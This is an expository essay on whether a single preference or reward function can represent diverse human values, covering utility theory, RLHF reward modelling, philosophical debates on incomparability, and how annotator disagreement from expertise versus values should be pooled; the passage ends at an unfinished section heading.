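# Whether one preference function can represent diverse human values

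## What a preference function is and how one is fitted to many people's choices

A preference function assigns each option in a set a single number, or scalar, so that the preferred of any two options gets the higher number. The options can be holidays, tax policies or a chatbot's possible answers. Economists and philosophers call it a utility function and use it to describe the preferences of one person or a whole society. AI developers fit one to human judgements, call it a reward model, and train a language model to write text that scores highly on it. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

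Economists have long asked whether one function can represent many people's preferences. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) brought the question into the AI literature in its present form in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, where they wrote, "A single reward function cannot represent a diverse society of humans." They classed this as a fundamental limitation, meaning that fully overcoming it would require a method other than RLHF. How far their claim holds depends on what "represent" means. Decision theorists have a precise definition for the simplest case, a single person.

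### When numbers can stand for preferences

A person's preference relation specifies, for any two options A and B, whether she finds A at least as good as B. She strictly prefers A to B if she finds A at least as good as B but not the reverse, and she is indifferent between them if she finds each at least as good as the other. A function u represents her preferences if, for every A and B, u(A) ≥ u(B) exactly when she finds A at least as good as B.

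When the set of options is finite, a function representing a person's preferences exists if and only if those preferences are complete and transitive, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015). Preferences are complete if, for any two options, she finds one at least as good as the other. They are transitive if, whenever she finds A at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, she also finds A at least as good as C.

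A preference function u can't represent preferences that form a loop, because if someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, u(A) would have to be larger than itself. When someone can rank all the options, with ties allowed, we can construct u by scoring each option by the number of options it is at least as good as, including itself. For example, if a doctor ranks four answers to a medical question with P first, Q and R tied, and S last, the scores are 4, 3, 3 and 1.

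Philosophers dispute both conditions. The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump argument. Someone with the loop above who owns A will pay a little to swap it for C, a little more to swap C for B, and more again to get back to A, so she ends up with what she started with and less money. Larry Temkin and others reply that different features may matter in different comparisons (speed for one pair of cars, safety for the next, beauty for the last), so a loop need not be a mistake. John Broome answers that transitivity is part of what "better" means, and that the value of a fully described option cannot depend on what it is compared with.

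Completeness looks weaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether a person must be able to compare making two more people literate with letting two more people reach the age of sixty. If preferences are judgements, she may have none here, and the options may be incomparable. If preferences are only dispositions to choose, as revealed preference theory holds, completeness follows automatically because she has to pick something. Casper and colleagues trace RLHF back to revealed preference theory, which matters because an annotator (a person whose judgements of AI responses serve as training data) who must click on one of two responses records a preference whether or not she has one.

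With infinitely many options, completeness and transitivity may not guarantee that a utility function exists. Suppose someone compares bundles of two goods, always wants more of the first, and considers the second only to break ties. Economists call such preferences lexicographic, and Gerard Debreu showed that no standard utility function represents them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences*. The function would have to give every possible amount of the first good its own stretch of the number line, but there are more amounts than separate stretches. This exception does not apply to chatbot answers, since there are only finitely many texts below any given length.

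### Gambles and the size of a difference

The doctor's numbers 4, 3, 3 and 1 are ordinal, which means that only their order matters. The numbers 100, 7, 7 and −2 would represent the same ranking, so averaging ordinal numbers is a mistake. Suppose one pair of options has ordinal scores of 2 and 4, and another has 0 and 5. The first pair has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. Changing the 5 to a 10 keeps all four scores in the same order, but now the second pair has the higher average, 5 against 3.

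Cardinal numbers also show how far apart options are in a person's preferences, and the standard way to get them is to ask about gambles. Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least. A researcher offers her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and varies the odds until she is indifferent. If that happens at a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, Bangkok gets 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

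In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when this procedure is legitimate. Their theorem has four axioms. Completeness and transitivity must hold for gambles as well as sure things. Continuity requires that if an option ranks between a worse and a better one, some gamble on those two is exactly as good as it. Independence requires that if B is at least as good as A, then B mixed with a third option C is at least as good as A mixed with C in the same proportion. A person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u such that she ranks gambles by their expected utility, which is the average of u weighted by the probabilities. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit, so the traveller's 0, 0.75 and 1 could equally be 1, 4 and 5.

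People do violate the axioms. In a famous example from the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. The second choice is the first with a 66% chance of $2,400 removed from both options. Under Independence, removing that shared chance should not change which option a person prefers, so no expected-utility function fits both choices.

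For groups, the more important restriction is that the theorem concerns only one agent. Two travellers may have identical scores of 0, 0.75 and 1 even if one would love to visit Cardiff and the other merely considers it the least bad option. The theorem doesn't justify adding their utilities together. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes the theorem as the justification for building such functions. Read strictly, it justifies building one for a single agent, whereas a reward model is usually fitted to many people's choices.

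### From many choices to one reward model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they have the language model generate answers, score those answers with the reward model, and adjust the language model towards the answers that score well. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process that also includes instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can verify the answer. It is still the main method for training on style and on preferences that are hard to quantify.

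Lambert and colleagues describe projects that collected people's preferences as rankings of several responses, scores from 1 to 5 followed by a ranking, or choices between two responses. Developers often reduce all of these to pairwise comparisons, each with one chosen and one rejected response, which discards how strong the preference was.

The comparisons are then pooled into one dataset. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual record as a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected response. The record has no field for who made the judgment, so the dataset doesn't show whether the comparisons came from one person or two hundred.

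MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 comparisons, is unusual because it keeps four separate judgements of each, two from ordinary crowdworkers and two from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on reward modelling, used one of the four at random to imitate typical RLHF data. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) used all four. On the 2,885 items where the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers, the experts and crowdworkers chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. That subset leaves out the harder items, and the figure for the whole dataset ranges from 2.5% to 29.8% depending on how ties are broken, so the exact rate is uncertain. None of these figures could be calculated if the judgements had been pooled. Jha could not make the same comparison on HelpSteer2, another public dataset, because it provides combined scores and no annotator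 identities.

**Fitting.** The most common choice here is the Bradley–Terry model. Write r(y) for the score of response y to a given prompt. The chance that an annotator prefers y to another response z is then

P(y over z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z))))

Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing. If two options have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A difference of ln 3 (the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.10) makes the odds three to one in favor of the higher-scoring option, which is a 75% chance, and a difference of ln 9 (about 2.20) raises that chance to 90%.

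The reward model itself is a neural network, commonly a language model with a final layer that puts out one number. Its training minimises a loss, which for each recorded pair is

loss = log(1 + e^(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected))))

and which Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, sum over the whole dataset. Suppose 100 annotators compare responses A and B, and 75 choose A. If both responses have the same score, the total loss is 69.3. It falls to 56.2 when A is ahead by ln 3 and climbs again to 79.9 when A is ahead by 3. So the fit settles at ln 3, where the predicted share matches the observed one.

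The score therefore tracks the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers one response to the other, which is how Halpern and colleagues define the target. In the formal model in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025), each annotator has their own reward function, a random draw decides who answers each query, and the fitting algorithm gets no information about who it was. The fitted score is the same whether a 75% share comes from 75 people who would always choose A and 25 who would always choose B, or from 100 people who would each choose A three times out of four.

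The gap between two Bradley–Terry scores measures how lopsided the choices between two responses were, not how much better one response is for anybody. The scores are therefore not von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. Casper and colleagues give the example of an evaluator who values every action of type A at 1, and values 40% of type B actions at 10 and the rest at 0. The evaluator prefers A in 60% of comparisons, although B's average value is 4.

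**Training the policy.** The policy is the language model seen as a rule that gives each possible response a probability. Developers look for the policy that maximises

average score − (1/β) × KL(policy, starting model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have drifted from those of the model it started as. The penalty is there because the reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement. Without it, Casper and colleagues report, language models often learn to produce nonsensical text.

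Developers choose β, and a larger β means a weaker penalty. In the ideal solution, each response's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(β × score). If annotators prefer A to B three to one, so that A scores higher by ln 3, and the two responses started out equally likely, the policy produces A three times as often as B when β is 1 and 27 times as often when β is 3.

### Three meanings of "represent"

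Suppose three quarters of the annotators rank three responses in the order A, B, C, and the remaining quarter rank them C, B, A.

Representing preferences can mean *reproducing one person's ranking*, as in the theorems above. Some function does this perfectly for each annotator here, but no single function can do it for both camps, because it would have to rank A above C and C above A.

Representing diverse preferences can also mean *predicting what share of people prefers each response*. Disagreement alone doesn't prevent this. With only two responses, some score gap matches any split short of unanimity. With three, the Bradley–Terry model may be unable to match every split at once. In the example, 75% prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C, and 75% also prefer A to C. But scores that match the first two figures imply odds of nine to one for A over C, or 90%. If the annotators compare each pair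 equally often, the best available fit predicts about 68% for A over B and for B over C, and about 82% for A over C. Each prediction is off by about seven points, even though the fit ranks the responses exactly as the larger camp does.

Finally, a function can *serve as a fair collective ranking*, but its predictive accuracy does not determine whether it is fair. One person may think the larger camp should get its way, while another may prefer B because nobody ranks it last. Halpern and colleagues argue that fitting a reward model to people who disagree amounts to choosing a rule for combining their preferences, even if the developers think of it as statistics. In the ideal case, they argue, that rule ranks options by Borda score, which is the average share of people who prefer an option to a randomly drawn alternative.

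Casper and colleagues' denial is strongest if it is about individual rankings, because a single pair of people who disagree would prove it. The studies they cite found that annotators agreed with each other, or with the researchers, only 63% to 77% of the time. Those rates alone are not evidence against a function meant to predict the share of people who prefer each option, since it can output 70% as easily as 100%. But much of their complaint is that current methods treat differences between annotators as noise, so the majority wins and under-represented groups may lose out. That objection is about fairness, and judging it requires a standard of fairness that agreement rates cannot provide.

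## Whether one person's values fit on a single scale

A preference function can represent a person's values exactly only if she can rank every pair of options, with ties allowed. Many philosophers doubt that anyone can, because people care about several different things and may have no way to weigh them against each other. If they are right, a single score can fail to represent even one annotator's values accurately.

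### Several values, no common unit, no ranking

Philosophers have used the word "incommensurable" for several different claims, only some of which are a problem for a preference function. Ruth Chang's *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (2013) distinguishes these claims.

Value pluralism is the claim that there are several basic values, which do not reduce to a single one. Beauty would reduce to pleasure if a painting's beauty were nothing more than the pleasure it gives its viewers. Jeremy Bentham thought all values reduce to pleasure in this way. Isaiah Berlin, a leading pluralist, stressed that basic values clash. For example, justice may require a judge to punish a criminal when mercy would require her to forgive him. A political ideology built around one value therefore has to sacrifice others. People can still rank options when values clash. The judge may regard both values as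 basic, regret whatever she gives up, and still be certain that a short sentence is better than a long one or none.

Chang uses "incommensurability" to mean only the lack of a common unit. If fairness and pleasure have no common unit, nobody can say that a progressive tax is three times as valuable as a slice of blueberry pie. A person might still prefer the tax to the pie, and an ordinal preference function needs only that ranking. A cardinal function doesn't need a common unit in advance either, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's method builds the scale from that person's choices between gambles.

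Incomparability is a more serious problem for a single scale. Two options are incomparable if neither is better and they are not equally good. Numbers cannot represent this relation, because of any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. Joseph Raz and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* call this relation incommensurability, and this difference in terminology is one reason the literature is hard to follow. Options can be incomparable in one respect and comparable in another. For example, one career may clearly offer more financial security than another even if the two are incomparable overall.

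Pluralism does not prove that incomparability exists, because an excellent example of one value is usually better than a poor example of another. Raz argued for incomparability from a more specific case, in which a stranger offers someone a large sum to leave her spouse for a month. She is typically indignant, and Raz thought she is right to be, because people can have companionship only if they refuse to compare it with money. He did not think companionship is worth more than money, since then anyone who chose the money would be acting against reason. Chang replies that people who would not sell a friendship would often pay to have one, which suggests that they rank friendship above money, at least up to some sum.

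### The small-improvement argument

The main argument for incomparability needs no special view of friendship. In Raz's example, a person could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. The argument compares the two as careers for her, everything considered:

1. The legal career is neither better nor worse than the musical one.
2. The legal career with an extra $1,000 in salary is better than the same career without it.
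3. The legal career with the extra $1,000 is still not better than the musical career.
4. Therefore the two original careers are not equally good either.

The conclusion follows because anything better than one of two equally good options is also better than the other. If law and music were equally good, a $1,000 raise would make law better, which contradicts premise 3. A preference function has the same problem because it can express "neither preferred" only by giving both careers the same number, and then any raise breaks the tie.

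The argument predates Raz's use of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, R. Duncan Luce published a version of it about preferences in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa, who later co-wrote a standard work on combining several values into one function.

When someone can't rank two careers, some philosophers, including Donald Regan, hold that one is better or the two are exactly equal, and that the chooser can't tell which. This is plausible for careers, whose quality depends on decades still to come. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, answers with a case where there seems to be nothing left to find out. Someone tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea and judges that neither tastes better to her. A slightly more fragrant cup of the tea would taste better than the first cup of tea, but not better than the coffee. She knows how both drinks taste, and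 she is the authority on which tastes better to her. A critic would have to claim that she cannot discover a fact about her own taste.

The critic could concede the point about drinks and still claim not to know which career is better. Chang therefore gives a second answer, which doesn't rely on anyone being confident about a particular pair. It uses a long series of legal careers that differ only in salary. The highest-paid are better than the musical career, and the lowest-paid are worse. Chang assumes that one dollar cannot change a career from worse than a very different one to better than it. So the series must include a legal career that is neither better nor worse than the musical one. If those two were equal, fifty cents more would make the legal career better and fifty cents less would make it worse. Those two salaries differ by one dollar, which contradicts the assumption, so the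 careers are not equal.

Someone who believes in an exact hidden ranking will reject the assumption about the dollar, since even a gram can decide which of two sacks is heavier. But they must then accept that, at some salary, one dollar determines whether a person would do better as a lawyer or as a clarinettist.

John Broome (1997), in *Is incommensurability vagueness?*, thinks that a ranking with no definite answer is vague. He compares an adventurous career with a row of secure ones that differ only in income. The best paid are better than the adventurous career and the worst paid are worse, but for some in the middle there may be no definite answer. If these were incomparable with the adventurous career, it would be false that the secure career is better and false that the adventurous one is. Broome thinks these statements are neither true nor false, much as it may be neither true nor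 false that a man with thinning hair is bald.

Broome's argument depends on what he calls the collapsing principle: if it is false that Y is better than X, and not false that X is better than Y, then X is better than Y. He defends it by imagining an official who must name a suburb of Canberra after the greater of two Australians, Exe and Wye. If she finds it false that Wye is greater but not false that Exe is, she should obviously choose Exe. He thinks this could be obvious only if Exe is greater.

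Suppose the middle zone contained incomparable careers and had blurred edges. At the upper edge, it would be false that the adventurous career is better, and neither true nor false that the secure one is better. The collapsing principle implies that the secure career would then be better, so the edge would not be blurred. Incomparability therefore requires sharp edges, where a tiny change in income takes a career from "better" to "definitely not better". Broome finds such edges implausible and concludes that the whole zone is vague.

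The collapsing principle is the weakest part of Broome's argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports many counterexamples and advises caution about his conclusion. In *Incommensurability and Vagueness*, Wlodek Rabinowicz also doubts the argument and builds a model of value that allows both vagueness and incomparability. Broome concedes that his own view keeps a sharp boundary between careers of which "better" is true and those of which it is neither true nor false, but he regards this as the lesser evil. *The small improvement argument* (2008) makes a more modest objection, that the argument in its title cannot distinguish incomparability from vagueness in "better than". That objection could stand even if the collapsing principle is false. It seems to me a fair reading of the evidence from examples, because a person who hesitates between law and music will hesitate in the same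 way on either view.

Chang accepts that the careers are neither better nor worse than each other, nor equally good, but denies that this makes them incomparable. She thinks that people who recognise only these three relations may have overlooked a fourth, which she calls parity. In the same way, someone who recognised only "better" and "worse" would overlook equality and wrongly call equally good things incomparable.

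Chang's argument for a fourth relation, besides "more", "less" and "equally", starts with Mozart and Michelangelo. She supposes that neither is more creative than the other and that they are not equally creative. She then imagines a row of sculptors running from Michelangelo down to a hopeless one, Talentlessi, each slightly worse than the one before in one respect. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so the two are comparable. Chang claims that a small change in one respect cannot make comparable things incomparable. If so, Mozart is also comparable with the sculptor just above Talentlessi, and so on up the row to Michelangelo. Since none of the three usual relations holds between Mozart and Michelangelo, they must be related in a fourth way.

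She limits the claim about small changes to cases where people balance one respect against another, because it fails where a fixed rule settles comparisons. Suppose one state of society counts as better than another only if somebody gains and nobody loses. If two people have welfare of 10 and 9 in one state, and 9 and 10 in the other, the states are incomparable. Raising the 9 in the second state to 10 is then enough to make that state better.

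The argument also resembles the old puzzle about heaps. If removing one grain never turns a heap into something else, then a single grain must be a heap. Chang suggests that the puzzle may not apply to "comparable" because, unlike "bald", it does not come in degrees, though she is not sure this settles the matter. In *Heaps and Chains*, Elson (2014) argues that this defence fails and that Chang's argument relies on vagueness.

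A preference function cannot represent parity or incomparability, because one number can only be greater than, less than or equal to another. Chang argues in *Parity, interval value, and choice* that giving each option a range of numbers does not solve this problem. The difference between parity and incomparability matters more for the person choosing. Chang holds that a choice can be justified only between comparable options, so many hard choices could be justified if their options are on a par rather than incomparable. Amartya Sen sets a weaker requirement, under which a person may choose any option as long as no available option is better.

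### The case for a single scale

The clarinettist gives up law to play music, whatever she thinks about comparing careers. Defenders of a single scale point out that nobody can avoid such trade-offs, and that people who make them without a consistent ranking can end up worse off.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how someone can lose money through a series of choices that each look reasonable. A musician who turned down a legal career is later offered a slightly worse legal career. She regards neither her current career nor the new one as better, so she may switch. She is then offered a musical career slightly worse than her original one, and again she may switch. Finally, she pays a little to return to her original career, so she ends where she began with less money. Someone who followed a single utility function would refuse one of the first two switches, because accepting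 both would mean scoring the worse musical career at least as high as the original.

Broome answers that a person who chooses law over music has also chosen it over less successful musical careers, and should stick to that choice unless she disowns it. This would prevent the loss, so the example does not prove that rational preferences must be complete. It does show that someone with gaps in her preferences has to keep track of what she has already turned down, while a person who follows a utility function can ignore her past choices.

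The positive case comes from multi-attribute utility theory, which Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). They considered people who care about several attributes at once and whose preferences between gambles satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Such a person already has a utility function. Keeney and Raiffa worked out when it splits into parts that she can assess one attribute at a time. The simplest form is additive:

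u(x, y) = k₁u₁(x) + k₂u₂(y)

Here u₁ and u₂ score the two attributes from 0 to 1, and the weights k₁ and k₂ add up to 1. This form is correct exactly when the attributes are additively independent, meaning that her preferences between gambles depend only on the chance of each level of x and the chance of each level of y, not on which levels occur together.

A job can have high or low income and plenty of free time or little. Suppose one coin toss gives either high income with plenty of time or low income with little time, and another gives either high income with little time or low income with plenty. Both offer a 50% chance of high income and a 50% chance of plenty of time, so a person with additively independent preferences is indifferent between them. If her weights are 0.6 for high income and 0.4 for plenty of time, the first toss gives a value of 1 or 0 and the second gives 0.6 or 0.4,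 so both average 0.5.

Someone else may think that free time is worth little without money to enjoy it. She gives 0.4 to high income with little time and only 0.2 to low income with plenty, so the tosses average 0.5 and 0.3. No additive function fits her, but a single function still does:

u = 0.4u₁ + 0.2u₂ + 0.4u₁u₂

The last term adds utility for having both together. Keeney and Raiffa derived this form from a weaker condition, mutual utility independence. It requires that her preferences between gambles on income do not depend on how much free time she is sure of having, and vice versa.

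A person can therefore care about several values and still have a single preference function, even when the values interact. But the theory assumes that her preferences are complete, meaning that she can compare any two options, and it cannot make them complete if they aren't. An analyst finds the weights by asking how much of one attribute the person would give up for more of another, and if the person has no answer, the weight doesn't exist.

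### Two formal failures

Some people think one value takes priority over another regardless of the amount of each. Chang's example is the use of one's limbs, which might outrank any amount of chocolate. The extreme version is the lexicographic preference that Debreu showed no real-valued function can represent.

A single numerical scale cannot represent the preferences of someone who puts safety lexically before comfort, accepting any loss of comfort for any gain in safety, if both vary continuously from 0 to 1. Each safety level would need its own interval on the number line to rank the comfort levels within it, and these intervals could not overlap. Each interval would contain a different fraction, but there are more real numbers between 0 and 1, and therefore more safety levels, than there are fractions.

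The proof relies on continuous quantities. If safety and comfort are each scored in whole numbers from 0 to 9, the formula 10 × safety + comfort reproduces the lexical ranking. But the probabilities a policy assigns to answers vary continuously. If a developer ranks policies first by the chance of a safe answer and then by the chance of a helpful one, and the two chances can vary independently, no single function represents her ranking.

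A large weight on safety only approximates a strict lexical priority. If the chance of safety counts 1,000 times as much as the chance of helpfulness, a policy that is 0.01 percentage points less safe still scores higher if it is 20 percentage points more helpful. Many people would accept that exchange. The theorem rules out representing strict lexical priorities, but these are probably rare. Few people live as if the slightest gain in safety outweighed every comfort, since they would hardly leave the house.

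Incomplete preferences seem more common. Robert Aumann showed in 1962 that, under suitable conditions, even if a person's preferences between gambles are incomplete, a single utility function can give A a higher expected utility than B whenever she prefers A to B. But the function may also rank A above B when she has no preference between them, so nobody can tell from the function alone where her preferences are incomplete.

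In *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (2004), Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok used a set of utility functions to represent the preferences of a person who may be unable to rank some pairs of options. They dropped completeness but kept transitivity, independence and a form of continuity. Such a person finds A at least as good as B exactly when every function in the set gives A at least as much expected utility as B.

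Suppose the person choosing between law and music cares about security and artistic fulfilment. She is sure that security deserves at least half the weight and no more than 0.6, but she can't say more than that. Two functions are enough to represent her, one for each end of the range:

| Career | Security | Fulfilment | Weights 0.6 and 0.4 | Weights 0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
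| Law with a raise | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.575 |
| Music | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

Both functions rank law with a raise above law without one, so she prefers the raise. But they rank law and music differently, with or without the raise, so she has no preference between music and either version of law. This is the pattern in the small-improvement argument, and no single function reproduces it. A weight of 6/11 on security makes law and music equal, but then even the smallest raise puts law ahead.

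The table does not settle the philosophical dispute. Broome discusses a similar device from Sen, who allowed a range of weights for different people's good and counted one social arrangement as better than another if it scored higher under every set of weights. Broome treats each set of weights as one way of making "better" precise, so when the sets disagree, it is vague which arrangement is better. Someone who believes in incomparability can use the same numbers and conclude that neither arrangement is better. Rabinowicz also leaves open that a vector of numbers might represent options that single numbers cannot.

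All the functions in the set do agree on one puzzle, an example from Caspar Hare reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Applied to the careers, it offers a choice between two gambles on a coin toss. The first gives a slightly improved law career on heads and a slightly improved music career on tails. The second gives the unimproved music career on heads and the unimproved law career on tails. Whichever way the coin lands, the first gamble's prize is not better than the second's, yet the first offers an even chance of the same two careers, each improved. Hare recommends the first gamble, and every function in the set ranks it higher because its average value is higher whatever the weights.

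### Whether a scalar reward is enough

Reinforcement learning researchers have debated a similar question. In their standard setting, an agent acts in steps, receives a scalar reward after each one, and learns to maximise the expected total. David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed in *Reward Is Enough* (2021) that maximising reward could be enough to produce intelligence and its associated abilities. They thought this approach could handle multiple objectives, since a scalar reward can represent a weighted combination of them.

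Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar Reward Is Not Enough* (2022). They accepted much of the case for reward maximisation but rejected the assumption that the reward should be a single number. A designer who combines objectives into a scalar has to fix their weights before training, whereas an agent that receives a vector of rewards, one for each objective, can learn how each course of action affects every objective and adjust when priorities change. Vamplew and colleagues also thought scalar rewards too risky for aligning powerful systems with human values, because an agent may pursue a badly chosen combination of objectives to harmful extremes. Some developers of reward models have since moved towards scoring several dimensions separately.

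The two sides are partly answering different questions. If a person's priorities are complete and fixed, and satisfy the axioms for gambles, one utility function already contains their ranking of outcomes, so a vector adds nothing to it. Vamplew and colleagues have a stronger case when priorities are unsettled or likely to change. An outcome with a total of 0.6 could be secure and dull or precarious and fulfilling, and someone who later changes the weights needs to know which.

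In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023), Michael Bowling, John Martin, David Abel and Will Dabney worked out exact conditions for the hypothesis that all goals can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward. They found that von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, applied to whole histories of what an agent does and observes, are not sufficient. There must also be a consistent way of trading earlier steps against later ones.

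When later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the extra condition is that the person must be indifferent between two coin tosses, for any first step and any two possible futures, A and B. One toss gives either the first step followed by A, or B alone. The other gives either the first step followed by B, or A alone. Someone who likes variety on holiday violates this condition. For example, a beach day or a mountain day alone might be worth 1 to her, one of each worth 2, and two beach days worth only 1. If the first step and A are both beach days and B is a mountain day, the first toss gives two beach days or one mountain day, which averages 1. The second gives a beach day followed by a mountain day, or one beach day, which averages 1.5. She has a utility function over whole holidays, but no fixed reward for each kind of day adds up to it. A reward that could depend on the earlier days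 would work.

This condition matters less than completeness for a reward model that scores a whole answer once. Bowling and colleagues' theorem assumes completeness, so it gives no reason to think that a scalar reward can represent the preferences of the person torn between law and music.

### Conflicting principles and uncertain rankings

Peter Eckersley (2018) argued in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that ethics gives a further reason to avoid a single ranking. Philosophers who study how to compare populations have proved that some sets of attractive principles cannot all be true.

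An example based on Derek Parfit's work compares three populations. Population A has a million people, each with welfare of 100. Population B has the same million people at 101, plus 99 million others at 1, whose lives are barely worth living. Population C has 100 million people, each at 3. B seems better than A, since the original million are better off and the extra people have lives worth living. C seems better than B, since welfare is equal and both the average and the total are higher. Yet many people are sure that A, where everyone flourishes, is better than C. These three judgements form a loop, like those that majority voting can produce in a group, so no preference function can satisfy them all.

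Eckersley concluded that systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not have an objective function in the strict mathematical sense. He considered two alternatives. One is a partial ordering, which leaves some comparisons open. In the example, any two of the three judgements imply the reverse of the third, so a partial ordering must leave at least two of the comparisons open to avoid contradicting any judgement. The other is a probability distribution over complete rankings. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the three judgements, so the probabilities of violating each must add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be a third or more. Eckersley proved lower bounds of this kind on the uncertainty the impossibility theorems require.

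His argument is strong against a designer who is certain of one complete ranking, since she must also be certain that at least one compelling principle is false. It is weaker as a guide to what a system should do instead. If each possible ranking comes with utilities on a common scale, and the system chooses the option with the highest average utility across them, that average is a single preference function. The uncertainty affects the scores but leaves no comparison undecided. To leave some comparisons undecided, a designer needs a different rule for cases where the rankings disagree, such as referring the decision to a person or, as Sen would allow, permitting any option unless another is better.

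## How differences of expertise and differences of value produce disagreement

Even if every annotator could rank every response, their rankings would differ. Some differences are mistakes that a developer would want to remove, and others come from what people care about. The developer can't tell which kind is present from a click on the preferred response alone.

### Four sources of a split judgement

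Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she can give ibuprofen to her 80-year-old mother, who takes the blood thinner warfarin, has a sore knee and hates seeing doctors. In one response, the chatbot warns against it because the two drugs together can cause serious bleeding, suggests paracetamol, and urges her to persuade her mother to see a doctor. In the other, it tells her that a few days of ibuprofen with food are fine and that seeing a doctor is her mother's own decision.

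Annotators could disagree about the cautious response because one of them made a mistake, such as clicking the wrong button or missing the warning while skimming. They could also know different facts. A pharmacist knows that the combination is dangerous, while someone who has taken ibuprofen for years may find the warning alarmist. They could read the task differently. The daughter asked only about ibuprofen, so an annotator who takes her literally may see the advice about the doctor as padding. Finally, they could have different values. Two annotators who agree about the drugs and about what the daughter is asking can still disagree about whether she should press her mother to see a doctor.

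Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, divide disagreement more simply, into annotation errors and human label variation. Annotation errors come from carelessness, misunderstood instructions or a faulty interface, and better training or clearer guidelines can reduce them. Human label variation comes from ambiguous tasks and subjective judgement, and they want developers to preserve it. They admit that the two are hard to tell apart in practice. Their division also has no obvious place for an annotator who has never heard of warfarin. She followed her instructions carefully, so she made no annotation error, but preserving her opinion about the drugs would not help the mother.

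### Pooling judgements about facts

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet worked out how a group can be more reliable than its members. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one correct, and each person is right with probability p, independently of the others. If p is above one half, the majority in a group with an odd number of people is right more often than a single member, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. When p is 0.6, a majority of five people is right 68% of the time and a majority of 101 people about 98% of the time. When p is below one half, adding people makes the majority less reliable. If five people are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only 32% of the time.

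Pooling annotators' votes helps with error because accidental clicks in opposite directions tend to cancel. It also helps when knowledge is spread across annotators, because each vote adds a little evidence. But the votes must be independent. If most annotators have never heard that warfarin and ibuprofen interact, they will tend to make the same mistake, and asking more people like them won't correct it.

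When some people know more than others, counting every vote equally wastes information. Suppose that answers A and B are equally likely beforehand, and that a judge who is right with probability p votes for A. That vote is p/(1−p) times as likely if A is correct as it is if B is correct. The ratios for independent votes multiply, so their logarithms add. In 1982 Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush showed that the most reliable rule gives each vote the weight

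w = ln(p/(1−p))

and picks the answer with the larger total.

A pharmacist who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20. A layperson who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, and five of them together get 2.03. If the pharmacist rejects ibuprofen and all five laypeople approve it, the weighted rule rejects it too. Given these votes, the pharmacist has a 54% chance of being right, and a sixth layperson who approved would reverse the result. In this group of six, the weighted rule always matches the pharmacist's vote, so it is right 90% of the time. Giving everyone one vote and breaking ties with a coin toss is right only 77% of the time. Someone who is right half the time gets no weight, and someone who is right 40% of the time gets −0.41, because her vote for A is evidence for B.

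A developer can estimate p by asking annotators questions with known answers. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene showed in 1979 how to estimate it from patterns of agreement when nobody knows the answers. Their method still assumes that each question has a correct answer.

Whether the daughter should press her mother may have no answer that is correct for everyone. If it has none, annotators have no probability of being right, and so no competence weight. A computer can still produce a number, which can mislead. Suppose 75 annotators favour caution and 25 favour the mother's independence whenever the two conflict, which happens in 60% of comparisons, and everyone agrees on the other 40%. A method that treats the majority's choice as correct will score the 25 as right only 40% of the time, give each of them a weight of −0.41, and count their support for a response as evidence against it.

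Some philosophers think moral questions have correct answers. If they are right, p exists for those questions too, but nobody can measure it without first settling at least some of them. A developer might still give older patients more say about how chatbots should talk to them. She would then be deciding whose values should count, which she could not determine from accuracy scores.

Voting is also a poor way to resolve different readings of the task, since each annotator may be right about the question she thinks the daughter asked. It would be better to specify what the daughter wants or have the chatbot ask her.

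### When beliefs and values differ together

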